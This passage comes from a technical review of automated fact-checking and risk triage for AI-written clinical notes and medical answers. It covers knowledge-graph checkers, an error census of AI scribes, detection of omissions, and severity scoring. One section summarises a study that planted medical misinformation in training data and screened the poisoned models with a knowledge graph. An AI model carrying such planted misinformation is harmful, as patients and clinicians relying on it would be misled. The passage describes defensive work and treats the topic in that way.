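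Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with a system called FAITH in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*. GPT-4o splits an answer into claims, and the software matches the two concepts in each claim to UMLS and finds the shortest path between them. The claim's score is the average similarity between the relations on the path and the claimed relation, divided by a penalty for the path. The penalty rises when the path runs through very general concepts or uses relations that seldom occur with the claimed one. The answer's score is the average over all its claims.

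Twenty UK clinicians rated model-written and official answers to 16 questions. FAITH's scores correlated with their ratings at 0.696, compared with 0.081 for BLEU-4, which counts word sequences shared with a reference answer. This shows that FAITH can help rank whole answers.

FAITH was less good at locating errors, which matters more for flagging. The clinicians marked the most incorrect claim in each answer they scored below full marks for factuality. FAITH found these claims with 65% precision and 59% recall. The marked claim was among the five lowest-scoring in 83.6% of the answers, but that is a modest result if an answer contains only eight or ten claims. The scores were still useful for deciding which answers to withhold. When Zhou and colleagues withheld GPT-4o's lowest-scoring exam answers, accuracy on the rest improved more than when they used the model's own uncertainty.

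A graph can also correct a check that relies on text alone. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) first uses language models to estimate whether retrieved medical passages support a claim, then adds a second score from the graph. The paper's example is the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The passages did not mention Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous reaction, so the text model gave a 93% probability that the claim was supported. The graph score was 5%, and the combined score was 18%, low enough to reject the claim.

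The software combines the two scores by taking a weighted average of their log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The text score of 93% has log-odds of 2.59, and the graph score of 5% has log-odds of −2.94. The combined score of 18% has log-odds of −1.52, which implies that the graph score had about three-quarters of the weight. In the final version, the software combines the scores only if the text score is above 70% and the graph score is below 30%. Otherwise it uses the text score alone. On average, about 12% of the claims that it could link to the graph met both conditions.

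Ji and colleagues report that, on claims where the combined and text-only verdicts differed, people agreed with the combined verdict 69.8% of the time and with the text-only verdict 63.4% of the time. These figures cannot both describe those claims, because a person can agree with at most one of two differing verdicts, so the rates cannot add up to more than 100%. The improvement may be real, but its size is unknown.

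The third test concerned deliberately corrupted models. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted medical misinformation in training data, then used a knowledge graph to screen the resulting models' output. According to NYU Langone, the team leader's medical centre, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the data increased the risk of harmful output, and common benchmarks did not reveal which models were affected.

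The filter caught 91.9% of the harmful content and had an F1 of 85.7%, which implies a precision of about 80%, so about one flag in five was false. The simulation was built around corrupted models. An ordinary model would produce fewer harmful statements, so a larger share of the flags would probably be false. Planted misinformation may also be easier to spot than small errors in a clinical note, such as a wrong dose or a relative's disease recorded as the patient's.

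### When a missing link causes a false flag

If the graph does not connect two concepts, the claim may be false, the graph may be incomplete, or the linker may have chosen the wrong concept. The three systems handle this differently. The filter that Alber and colleagues built flags any phrase it cannot match, according to AMPLYFI's *Data Poisoning* (2025), a software company's summary of the study. This catches more misinformation but also flags true claims that the graph lacks. FAITH labels a claim "unverifiable" if it cannot match the concepts, and leaves it out of the score. This avoids false flags, but an answer full of unknown terms could get a good score from the few claims that remain. MedRAGChecker falls back on the text score.

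Ji and colleagues tried to measure the effect of gaps in coverage by comparing two graphs. A graph built to find new uses for existing drugs covered 62.7% of the concept pairs in their claims, while BioPortal, which combines SNOMED CT with other terminologies, covered 94.2%. The share of claims marked as contradicted rose from 29.2% to 34.2% with the smaller graph and fell to 25.2% with BioPortal. They attribute the difference to coverage. For example, a true claim about ibuprofen's effects on the stomach was wrongly marked as contradicted because the smaller graph lacked the link.

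The figures do not establish this explanation, though it is plausible. Averaged across the three models that wrote the answers, the rate was 19.9% without a graph, 21.1% with the smaller graph and 15.0% with BioPortal. The smaller graph nearly doubled the rate for one model and halved it for another. The two graphs also used different scoring methods, so coverage was not the only difference between them.

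The type of claim matters too. When the graph changed a verdict, the new verdict was right for 72% of claims about side effects and 68% of those about treatments. For general lifestyle claims, the graph made 23% of the changed verdicts worse, usually because of a spurious link in the hierarchy. A team could therefore begin with drug safety, where graphs have the most relevant links.

Gaps can also arise before the software reaches the graph. In *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models*, Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues (2026) checked 219 links that two common programs had made between exam answers and UMLS. Only 36% of one program's links and 47% of the other's were correct. The rest were wrong or too general to be useful. They also found that some well-known systems keep only two of UMLS's many sources, which cuts the average number of linked concepts per exam question from about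 68 to one. A fact-checker built on such a small extract would treat most true claims as unknown.

A larger graph creates the opposite problem, because it connects almost everything. Zeng and colleagues started from the concepts in a typical research question and reached thousands of UMLS concepts within two steps and more than a million within five. A long path between a drug and a disease is therefore poor evidence that the drug treats the disease. The graph's quality also matters. FAITH got worse when Zhou and colleagues deleted 20% of the concepts at random and, separately, when they added 20% more links, all of them false.

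The safest policy is to mark a claim as contradicted only when the graph contains an explicit opposing fact, such as a contraindication for a drug that the model recommends. The score must also separate supporting links from opposing ones. Ji and colleagues list indications and contraindications together as direct links worth 0.9, so a team that copied the method without separating them could count a warning as support. If the software finds no link, the verdict should be "not found", and if it cannot identify the concepts, "not checkable". The reviewer should also see the path itself, because a clinician can often quickly tell whether it is relevant to the claim.

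## Which errors terminology checks catch and which they miss

Looking up codes, comparing statements with the source and applying medical rules each find different errors, and some errors pass all three checks. In the table below, "conditional" means a check finds the error only if the software has linked the text to the right concept and recorded its context, value and date correctly.

| Error | Code look-up | Comparison with the source | Rules |
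|---|---|---|---|
| Invented code | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Outdated code | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Condition the patient does not have | Missed | Conditional | Missed |
| Reversed negation | Missed | Conditional | Missed |
| Relative's disease recorded as the patient's | Missed | Conditional | Missed |
| Wrong dose | Missed | Conditional | Conditional, if outside the safe range |
| Wrong date | Missed | Conditional | Conditional, if the date is impossible |
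| Retracted plan recorded as carried out | Missed | Conditional | Missed |
| Invented examination | Missed | Conditional | Missed |
| Wrong cause or reason | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Omission | Missed | Conditional, if it also runs from source to output | Missed |

### Why errors get through

A code look-up accepts any real, current code and can't check prose. Using a linker to assign codes to a note doesn't solve this. The linker picks codes from the terminology, so they always exist, even when the note is wrong.

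The comparison with the source can fail even when the linker finds the right concept. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, catalogued the errors of three AI scribes, products that turn a consultation into a draft note. Several of their examples would get past a comparison that records too little detail:

- **Dose:** a clinician allowed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note had "500mg up to four times daily", which is half the dose. Software that extracts only the tablet strength finds 500 mg in both texts.
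- **Family history:** a note moved breast cancer from the patient's maternal grandmother to her mother. If the software stores both women as "person in family of subject", the statements match.
- **Retraction:** a clinician proposed a thumb splint, immediately changed it to a wrist brace, and the note recorded the thumb splint as applied. Software that codes each remark separately finds the splint in the transcript and accepts it.
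- **Examination:** during a telephone consultation, the clinician said that an examination was impossible, but the note had a physical examination section that described the patient's rash. The concept, person and time can all match what the patient said, because none of those fields records who observed the rash.

Dates fail in a similar way. One patient mentioned "last December" and the note listed December 2025, though nobody had stated the year. Software can flag the year as more specific than the source, but only if it leaves vague dates as they are instead of filling in a year itself.

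Rules miss errors that are medically possible. In one note, a temperature the patient took at home changed from 37°C to 13.7°C, which any range rule would flag. In another, the patient recalled an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) of about 7.7%, but the note had 7.0%. Both values are common, so only a comparison with the transcript could find the mistake.

A wrong reason is still harder to catch, because each concept can match on its own. For example, the earlier summary wrongly gave septic shock as the reason for an intubation. A knowledge graph might even support that false link, because septic shock is a common reason to intubate a patient.

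### A census of errors by three AI scribes

To see how often such errors occur, Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026. The set included 57 recorded British primary-care consultations with real clinicians and actors as patients, 45 simulated American outpatient visits, and 40 consultations the team wrote. One scribe produced two notes per consultation, bringing the total to 565 notes.

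Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times. Eleven searches each looked for a particular kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and the twelfth was open-ended. The searches found 13,678 possible errors, and the model rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each read the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject a possible error if the note was at all defensible. When they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided. This review kept 618 of the 5,898 possible errors, about one in ten.

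At least one of these findings appeared in 177 notes (31.3%). The three products had rates of 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3%, but they received the consultations in different ways, so the figures are not a fair ranking. None of the products had access to a patient record, which would normally supply the patient's name and sex. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the overall rate to 24.8%.

Two clinicians checked samples without knowing which findings the panel had kept. One, a study author, upheld 20 of 21 kept findings, and the other, who was independent, upheld 12 of 12. They also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be real errors, so the panel may have been too strict, or the clinicians may have tended to accept whatever someone had flagged.

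The 31.3% figure depends heavily on the standard of review, since a more lenient instruction raised the share of flagged notes in a sample from 28% to 97%. The study had no clinician-written notes for comparison, so the figure does not show whether scribes make more mistakes than doctors. Fox and colleagues sell evaluation software but did not use it in the census.

### How many of these errors a terminology check could find

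Of the 618 findings, 33.5% were wrong statements, 29.3% were additions, 23.1% were omissions and 7.4% were misplaced text. The other 6.6% fitted none of these classes. Fox and colleagues also sorted 563 of the findings into 17 narrower groups by similarity.

They did not run a terminology check on any of the errors. The sorting below is an inference from their descriptions and examples, and it assumes that every term is linked to the correct SNOMED CT concept.

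| What could find the error | Groups, with number of findings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the note with the transcript | Planned tests recorded as done (32), invented or altered symptom details (28), wrong diabetes results (21), counselling or denials that never took place (20), disease assigned to the wrong relative (18), false denials of swelling or redness (16), options recorded as prescriptions (14), retracted device recorded as applied (11) | 160 |
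| Comparing in both directions | Allergy and medication errors (111) | 111 |
| Comparing the transcript with the note | Missing diagnoses (53), missing advice about work (16) | 69 |
| Comparing dates, using the date of the visit | Invented calendar dates (44), invented years (21) | 65 |
| Probably no terminology check | Invented names and sexes (93), history written as examination (42), unmeasured or corrupted readings entered as measurements (13), urgent warnings reduced to routine follow-up (10) | 158 |

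By this count, a comparison could catch at most 405 of the 563 findings, or 72%. Real software would catch fewer, because linkers miss phrases and confuse contexts. The counts are also rough, because several searches could find the same error. The 618 findings represent only about 265 distinct errors, and all 18 findings about the wrong relative came from one consultation.

Allergies and medications need to be compared in both directions, from note to transcript and from transcript to note, because the scribe can add, omit or substitute them. In one note, the scribe replaced ibuprofen, which the patient took for menstrual cramps, with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Starting from the note would flag nifedipine, and starting from the transcript would show that ibuprofen was missing. In another case, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible on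 the recording, but the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. The patient had chest pain, so the invented allergy could have led a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

The census does not measure how often scribes write invalid or outdated codes. Fox and colleagues excluded errors in drug and code terminology because grading them properly requires a source such as RxNorm, SNOMED CT or the ICD.

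### Why audits disagree about omissions

Omissions made up 23.1% of errors in the census, a much smaller share than in earlier audits by human reviewers. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which omissions made up 54% of one scribe's errors and 83% of another's. Anderson and colleagues found 76.3% across five platforms, and Kernberg and colleagues found 86.3% when they gave transcripts to ChatGPT-4.

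Some of the variation comes from the products. The same reviewers assessed both of Biro's scribes, so the 29-point gap between the scribes is unlikely to come from the method. But the studies also used different methods to find omissions and different criteria for what counted as one. Kernberg's reviewers worked from a list of key facts that each note should contain, which makes a missing fact easy to notice.

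The census panel could reject an omission by arguing that the fact was unimportant or didn't belong in the note. It kept only 6.1% of the omissions that the dedicated search proposed, compared with 24.6% of the fabrications. If omissions had been kept at the same rate as fabrications, they would have been the largest class of error. The panel also accepted a fact as recorded if it appeared anywhere in the note, even under the wrong heading. This explained 10 of the 40 rejected omissions that Fox and colleagues examined.

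The share of omissions depended even on which model reviewed the candidates. When both models reviewed the same candidates with the same instruction, omissions made up 22.3% of the errors that Claude Opus 5 kept and 33.9% of those that GPT-5.5 kept.

The share of errors that are omissions also depends on how many other errors a study finds. The share of notes with an omission avoids this problem, and the results are closer on that measure. Taylor and colleagues, whose doctors reviewed their own AI-drafted notes, found omissions in 18% of notes, compared with 15.4% in the census. A hospital comparing its results with a published audit should therefore use the same unit as the audit and the same rule for facts that appear in the wrong section.

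### Asking a language model to check each statement

A language model can read the relevant passages of the record, so it can catch errors that comparing codes cannot detect. VeriFact, for example, found the false reason for intubation because it retrieved nursing notes that gave the real one.

The final paper, published in NEJM AI in December 2025, raised VeriFact's best agreement with clinicians from 92.7% to 93.2%. This score measures agreement with a consensus label, which three clinicians reached by majority vote and others settled where necessary. The highest agreement between individual clinicians was 88.5%, but mistakes by either clinician can lower that figure. A clinician would probably agree with the consensus more often than with a colleague. The two scores are therefore not directly comparable, though Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For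 Verifying Clinical AI Text* uses them to conclude that VeriFact is more consistent than human reviewers.

VeriFact also did worse on text written by people. Even when Chung and colleagues combined "Not Supported" and "Not Addressed" into one label, VeriFact agreed with clinicians on only about 79% of the statements. They link this to doctors' knowledge from outside the available notes, and expect accuracy to fall if a doctor edits an AI draft before the check. It may therefore be better to check the draft first and handle the doctor's additions separately.

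Splitting the text into statements can introduce new errors. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions that the tests had ruled out. The model turned this into a claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye, which makes no medical sense. The number of statements also depends on which model splits the text. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) cites a study in which some models produced up to 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as others. The error rate per statement could therefore change when a hospital replaces the model, even if the notes stay the same.

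*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* also criticises VeriFact for not identifying which facts matter most for a patient's care. Because VeriFact starts from statements in the summary, it cannot detect what the summary leaves out.

### Comparing repeated answers

Another method is to have the model write the same note several times. If only one of five drafts includes a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, the diagnosis is probably wrong and the software can flag it. This method doesn't require a terminology, and it can reveal an omission if some drafts include a fact that others leave out.

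Agreement between drafts is weak evidence that a statement is right, because a model can make the same mistake every time. All 53 missing diagnoses in the census came from one scribe and occurred in both of its note formats, which suggests that the product's design was responsible. More drafts from that scribe would probably have the same gap.

Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, tested ways to combine several answers into one, using four models on three clinical tasks. In one arrangement, three copies of a model answered separately and a fourth kept only the conclusions that at least two of them supported. In the others, the copies debated or rewrote one another's answers. The researchers measured the share of hallucinated claims in the explanation that came with each final answer.

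The hallucination rate changed clearly in 12 of 36 comparisons with a single copy of the same model. It fell in four, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and rose in eight, spread across the other three models. On medical exam questions, the two-out-of-three rule lowered GPT-5.4-mini's rate from 15.3% to 13.1% but raised the rate for Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model, from 29.7% to 32.6%. Using seven copies instead of three did not help either model.

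These experiments merged the answers instead of showing a person where they differed, so they do not directly measure how well disagreement flags errors. They suggest that a vote should not replace a check against the source. Most of the models also improved when shown which of their claims were wrong, so a reliable flag may be more useful than another answer from the same model.

### Plain rules about the visit

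Some errors can be detected from a single fact about the consultation. If the booking system lists a visit as a telephone call, software can flag every finding that the note presents as the result of a physical examination. This would catch "Chest clear on auscultation" in the example note. In the census, 42 findings from ten consultations were of this kind, equivalent to about 13 distinct errors.

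Similar rules could cover other groups in the census:

- **Identity:** the patient's name and sex must match the registration system. One scribe, unable to hear a patient's name, called the patient "Gemzar", which is a brand of chemotherapy drug.
- **Allergies:** a note that contains a prescription must also contain an allergy status.
- **Diagnosis:** the section for the clinician's impression must not be empty.
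- **Dates:** a date that replaces "yesterday" must be the day before the visit.

The allergy and diagnosis rules can find omissions without the transcript because they check for entries that every note of that type should have. They cannot verify that an entry is correct. If a scribe fills an empty allergy field with "none known", the note passes even if the patient has an allergy.

Plain rules also depend on accurate information about the visit. Fox and colleagues had no reliable label for which of their consultations were remote, so they could not calculate how often scribes invented examinations in remote visits. Rules can also flag real findings, because a patient may report a home blood pressure reading by telephone and a doctor can see a rash on video. The rule should therefore prompt a check of the finding's source instead of deleting the finding.

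### How well models find omissions

Neither a fixed rule nor a statement-by-statement check will detect that a particular patient's chest pain is missing from the note. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found that giving a language model the transcript and the note and asking what is missing also works poorly.

The researchers first needed notes with known omissions. Public collections of consultations include clinicians' notes, but all 98 notes the researchers checked had at least one material discrepancy with the transcript. They therefore corrected these notes, then made 500 copies with one error each. They removed a fact from 298 copies and added or changed one in the other 202.

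A GPT model scored each flawed note and its correct version under eight different sets of instructions. It gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when facts had been added or changed, but only 50% to 63% of the time when facts had been omitted. Guessing would have given 50%. Fox and colleagues attribute the difference to omissions leaving no false statement in the note to check.

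In practice there is no correct version to compare with, and the model did worse without one. With the instructions that had done best on pairs, it flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking for a simple pass or fail on completeness raised detection to about 40%, but the model also flagged 32% of the complete notes. Asking eight times instead of once made little difference. A Gemini model found about 20% of the omissions with few false alarms, so the result depends partly on the model.

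Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, much like the backward comparison of coded statements. Fox and colleagues tested two versions:

| | Separate steps | One long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Complete notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
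| What the reviewer sees | The missing fact | Only a score |

The version with separate steps flags a note if any fact it has graded as critical is missing. Averaging over all the facts worked much less well, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. The version with separate steps was weak at detecting added or changed content, so it needs to run alongside a check that starts from the note.

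These rates changed sharply on 261 real notes from the census. The version with separate steps flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission, but also 22.4% of the notes in which the panel found no error. If 154 of every 1,000 notes have an omission, as in the census, reviewers would receive about 80 of those notes and about 190 others. Some of the 190 may contain real omissions that the strict panel rejected, so the true false-alarm rate is probably lower. The long prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with an omission and 44.2% of those without an error. With a stricter threshold, chosen on the real notes, it flagged 32.2% and 5.2%. A hospital would therefore have to set the threshold using its own notes.

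Both versions almost always missed an omission when the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such cases, the separate steps caught none and the long prompt caught four. The other mention was usually under a different heading, as when a finding was missing from the examination section but still mentioned in the assessment. A search for SNOMED CT codes across the whole note would miss these omissions too, because it would find the code and count the fact as present. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately but have not yet tested this. For coded statements, that would mean storing the section heading with each concept and deciding in advance which facts belong in which section.

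## Scoring risk and choosing what people review

The checks can flag more than hospital staff have time to read. The step-by-step search for omissions that Fox and colleagues tested alone would send reviewers about 270 of every 1,000 notes. A team therefore needs a rule for which flags to read first and which to skip.

The rule starts from expected harm, p × s, where p is the probability that a statement is wrong and s is the severity of the error. A statement with a 10% chance of being wrong and a severity of 50 has an expected harm of 5. Reviewers can check a statement with a 90% chance of being wrong and a severity of 1 later, because its expected harm is only 0.9. For an omission, p is the probability that the note lacks a fact it should contain.

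### Estimating the probability of an error

Most checks return a verdict instead of a probability. A team can turn verdicts into probabilities by calculating the share of earlier flags of the same type that reviewers confirmed. For example, 57% of the flags from the six-test fact-checker for discharge summaries were correct, so a new flag would have a p of about 0.57. About 11% of the statements it left unflagged were unsupported, so an unflagged statement would have a p of about 0.11.

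Those averages cover flags of very different reliability. An invalid code is almost certainly an error, while a statement with the verdict "not found" may be something the clinician knew but nobody said aloud. The chance of an error also depends on what the statement is about. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested summaries of reports on clot removal after a stroke. About 45% of the hallucinations concerned which side of the body the vessel was on, and another 31% concerned which vessel the doctors had reopened. In summaries of that kind, "left" and "right" should have a higher p than other words.

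The linker's confidence also affects p, because a contradiction may not be real if the linker chose the wrong concept. Suppose 80% of contradictions are real when the linker is right and 5% are real when it is wrong. If the linker is 90% likely to be right about a phrase, p is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.73. If it is 50% likely to be right, p falls to about 0.43.

When two checks flag the same statement, p should usually rise, and it should rise more if the checks fail for different reasons. Two comparisons that use the same linker share its mistakes, so the second flag adds little. It is safer to estimate p from how often reviewers confirmed errors in statements flagged by both checks, and in those flagged by only one, than to combine the two probabilities with a formula that assumes independence.

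The resulting scores need calibration. Scores are calibrated if they match how often statements are wrong, so about 60% of the statements with a p of 0.6 should turn out to be wrong. To test this, the team sorts reviewed statements into bands by score and compares the scores in each band with the share of statements that reviewers found to be wrong. If 200 flags had scores near 0.8 and reviewers confirmed only 90 of them as errors, new flags in that band should get a p of 0.45.

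Confirmation rates based on small counts are unreliable. If reviewers have seen 20 flags of one type and confirmed 12, the observed rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. Rare types are better grouped with similar ones until more results come in. The reviewed cases must also include some that the software did not flag, which is one purpose of an audit sample. The team has to recalibrate after any change to the model, its prompt or the terminology.

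### Who sets the severity

Clinicians have to set s, because it depends on what the next reader of the note would do. Fox and colleagues gave their graders three tests to apply in order. An error is critical if a competent GP or the next clinician might act differently because of it. It is also critical if it removes a safety net or creates a later risk, for example by hiding an allergy. An error that only weakens the note as a record is supporting, and any other error is peripheral.

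Graders who could not decide between two levels had to choose the lower one, so that the study would not exaggerate the severity of errors. A hospital that uses the grades to decide what people review should probably choose the higher one, because a grade that is too low can leave a dangerous error unread.

Severity grades also have to exclude likelihood, or the calculation counts it twice. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026), a study of AI advice to caregivers, instructs graders to rate the severity of a consequence as if it occurs. This separates severity from likelihood, but it leaves out the chance that an uncorrected error hurts anyone. A false "no known drug allergies" does no harm until somebody prescribes a drug the patient is allergic to. For p × s to be an expected harm, s has to be the average harm from an uncorrected error, including the cases where no harm follows.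 If one in 50 such errors led to a reaction worth 1,000 units of harm and the rest caused no harm, s would be 20.

Clinicians often disagree about severity, so more than one should grade at least some of the errors. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians with at least five years' experience graded harm on a five-level World Health Organization scale, from no harm to death. A second set of grades for some cases let the researchers measure agreement.

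Grading by hand is slow. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical advice, needed 12,747 expert annotations. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) contrasts that approach with its own proposal to use juries of language models. A hospital can avoid much of the work by having clinicians grade types of error in advance. For example, they could agree once on how severe a wrong dose of a blood thinner is, and the software could then apply that grade to every flag of that type.

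The error types should include omissions. In *First, do NOHARM*, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases had a potentially severe error, depending on the model, and most of the severe errors were recommendations the model failed to make. The benchmark tests advice rather than notes, but a grading scheme for notes that covered only false statements would also leave out harm from omissions.

### What doctors found in 12,999 sentences

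One of the largest sets of severity grades for AI-written notes comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures. Each experiment used 25 consultations, and GPT-4 wrote most of the notes. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was major if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

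| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences examined | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (17% of errors) |
| Minor errors | 107 | 1,426 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm, which is true of individual errors. But they found more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so a hospital that reviewed only what the notes contain would miss most of the serious errors. The comparison is rough, because one missing fact may take up several sentences of conversation.

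Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of the note that sets out what colleagues and patients should do next. The published percentages are 21% for the plan, 10.5% for the assessment and 5.2% for symptoms. These appear to be shares of all 191 hallucinations, which would put 40 of the 84 major ones in the plan, 20 in the assessment and 10 in the symptoms. If so, reviewers with little time should read the plan first. Among major omissions, 55% concerned the patient's current problem, 35% the patient's history, medicines or allergies, and 10% the information and plan.

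The overall rates are a poor guide to p for any particular product. One experiment, in which GPT-4 extracted a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations, including 25 of the major ones. With the best prompts, 25 notes contained one or two major hallucinations. The overall rates also appear to include one experiment with notes written by clinicians and another that began with a note already containing errors. The version of GPT-4 dates from 2023, the consultations were mostly simulated, and all the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product used some of the prompts.

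Other studies do little to fill the gap. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which had analysed how errors might harm patients. It also cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* covered 100 visits and found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. That supports selective review, provided the software can identify the few errors that need prompt review.

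### Scoring text by its risky wording

A program can estimate severity from the words alone. Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, looked for wording that could hurt a patient who acted on it, such as instructions to stop a medicine, doses, advice about emergency care and the names of high-risk drugs. Each pattern has a weight that Doshi set by hand. The score adds the weights of the patterns in an answer and divides by a term that grows with the answer's length:

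score = (sum of weights) / (1 + ln(1 + number of tokens))

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A 20-token answer containing one pattern with a weight of 2 scores 0.49, while a 200-token answer containing the same pattern scores 0.32, even though the extra text doesn't make the instruction any safer. Adjusting for length this way is reasonable for Doshi's purpose, which is to compare how much risky language different models use, but a hospital that used the score to order its reviews should drop the division.

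Doshi tested three FLAN-T5 models and Phi-3-mini, all small and now old, on 200 invented patient questions. The largest FLAN-T5 model gave treatment instructions in 31% of its answers and urgent advice in 33.5%, compared with 2.5% and 2% for the middle-sized one.

The score ignores whether the advice is correct, so these results do not show that the largest model was more dangerous. Doshi states that the score does not detect hallucinations or measure what happens to patients. In one test question, a person with a severe headache, nausea and blurred vision asks whether to go to the emergency room. The right answer is probably yes, and it would raise the score. A list of risky patterns could still give a quick first estimate of s, but p has to come from a separate check.

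### Severity scales in safety standards

Hospitals already grade the severity of technical faults under safety standards. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Manufacturers decide which risks are acceptable. In England, the DCB0129 standard is also mandatory for companies that make health software, and DCB0160 is mandatory for organisations that use it.

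The safety case for the NHS's *Core Information Standard* includes a matrix that gives each hazard a level from 1 to 5. Level 1 is acceptable, 2 is tolerable, 3 is undesirable, and 4 and 5 are unacceptable.

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
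| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

"Minor" covers inconvenience and small injuries with a quick recovery. "Major" includes the death of one patient, and "catastrophic" requires death or lasting incapacity in more than one. A false statement in one person's note therefore cannot be catastrophic on this scale, even if it leads to that person's death. The "catastrophic" category suits faults that affect many notes, such as a scribe that omits every allergy.

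Asgari and colleagues used the same categories and gave each likelihood a percentage range, from under 1% for "very low" to over 90% for "very high". The likelihood category depends on whether the team counts sentences or notes. Their doctors found major hallucinations in 0.65% of sentences, which would be "very low". But there were 84 major hallucinations in 450 notes, so up to 19% of notes could have had at least one, which would be "medium".

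Some organisations multiply the two ranks. In an example from Gloucestershire Hospitals' *Risk rating Score Guide Matrix* (2023), a consequence of 3 and a likelihood of 3 give a rating of 9. The objection is that ranks show order, not amount. If "very low" is 1 and "very high" is 5, multiplying counts "very high" as five times as likely as "very low", although it is at least 90 times as likely on Asgari and colleagues' figures. A near-certain inconvenience would score 5 × 1 = 5, which is higher than the 1 × 4 = 4 for a "very low" chance of one patient's death.

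Multiplying likelihood by severity can also rank risks in the opposite order from the NHS matrix. With the categories numbered from 1 to 5, a medium likelihood of major harm scores 3 × 4 = 12, and a low likelihood of catastrophic harm scores 2 × 5 = 10. The matrix puts the first at level 3 and the second at level 4.

Looking up the level avoids that arithmetic, but the matrix is still unsuitable for ordering a review queue. It also ranks the near-certain inconvenience (level 3) above the very unlikely death (level 2), and it would sort thousands of flags into only five levels. The matrix is meant for deciding whether a hazard in a product needs more control.

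To multiply p by s, a team needs a severity scale whose ratios are meaningful. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* allows bands defined in numbers as well as in words, for example a likelihood between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year. For severity, the team can ask its clinicians how many errors of one type they would accept to prevent one of another. If they would accept ten, the second type should have ten times the severity. Their answers will be approximate, but they estimate the ratios the team needs.

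The English standards may soon change. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* reports that the standards were last updated in 2018 and that focus groups found they do not deal adequately with AI. NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management* gives 11 September 2026 as the closing date of the public consultation.

### Ranking by harm prevented per minute

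Expected harm measures what is at stake in a statement, but reading it may achieve little if the reviewer is unlikely to notice the error, or if checking it takes a long time. Let q be the probability that the reviewer catches an error that is there, and t the minutes the review needs. One review then prevents an expected harm of p × s × q, and each minute of it prevents

priority = p × s × q / t

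A reviewer with a fixed number of minutes prevents the most harm by working from the highest priority down. If one statement has a priority of 10 and another has a priority of 2, moving a minute from the second to the first prevents 8 more units of harm. No such move can help once the reviewer is following priority order. This order can fall slightly short of the best result when the next review is too long for the remaining time, but the loss is small when there are many short reviews.

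The table applies this to four flags. The first two are the denied penicillin allergy and the wrong ramipril dose in the telephone note. The third is an over-specific diagnosis, where the note has "viral bronchitis" but the source has only "bronchitis". The fourth is an abbreviation that the linker could not match to a concept. All the numbers are illustrative, and q is 0.7 throughout.

| Flag | p | s | t (minutes) | Priority |
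|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy conflict | 0.6 | 100 | 1 | 42 |
| Wrong dose | 0.5 | 40 | 1 | 14 |
| Over-specific diagnosis | 0.7 | 5 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Unlinked abbreviation | 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 0.7 |

Ranking by p alone would put the diagnosis first. A reviewer with two minutes would spend both on it and prevent about 2.5 units of harm, whereas checking the allergy and the dose in the same time would prevent 56.

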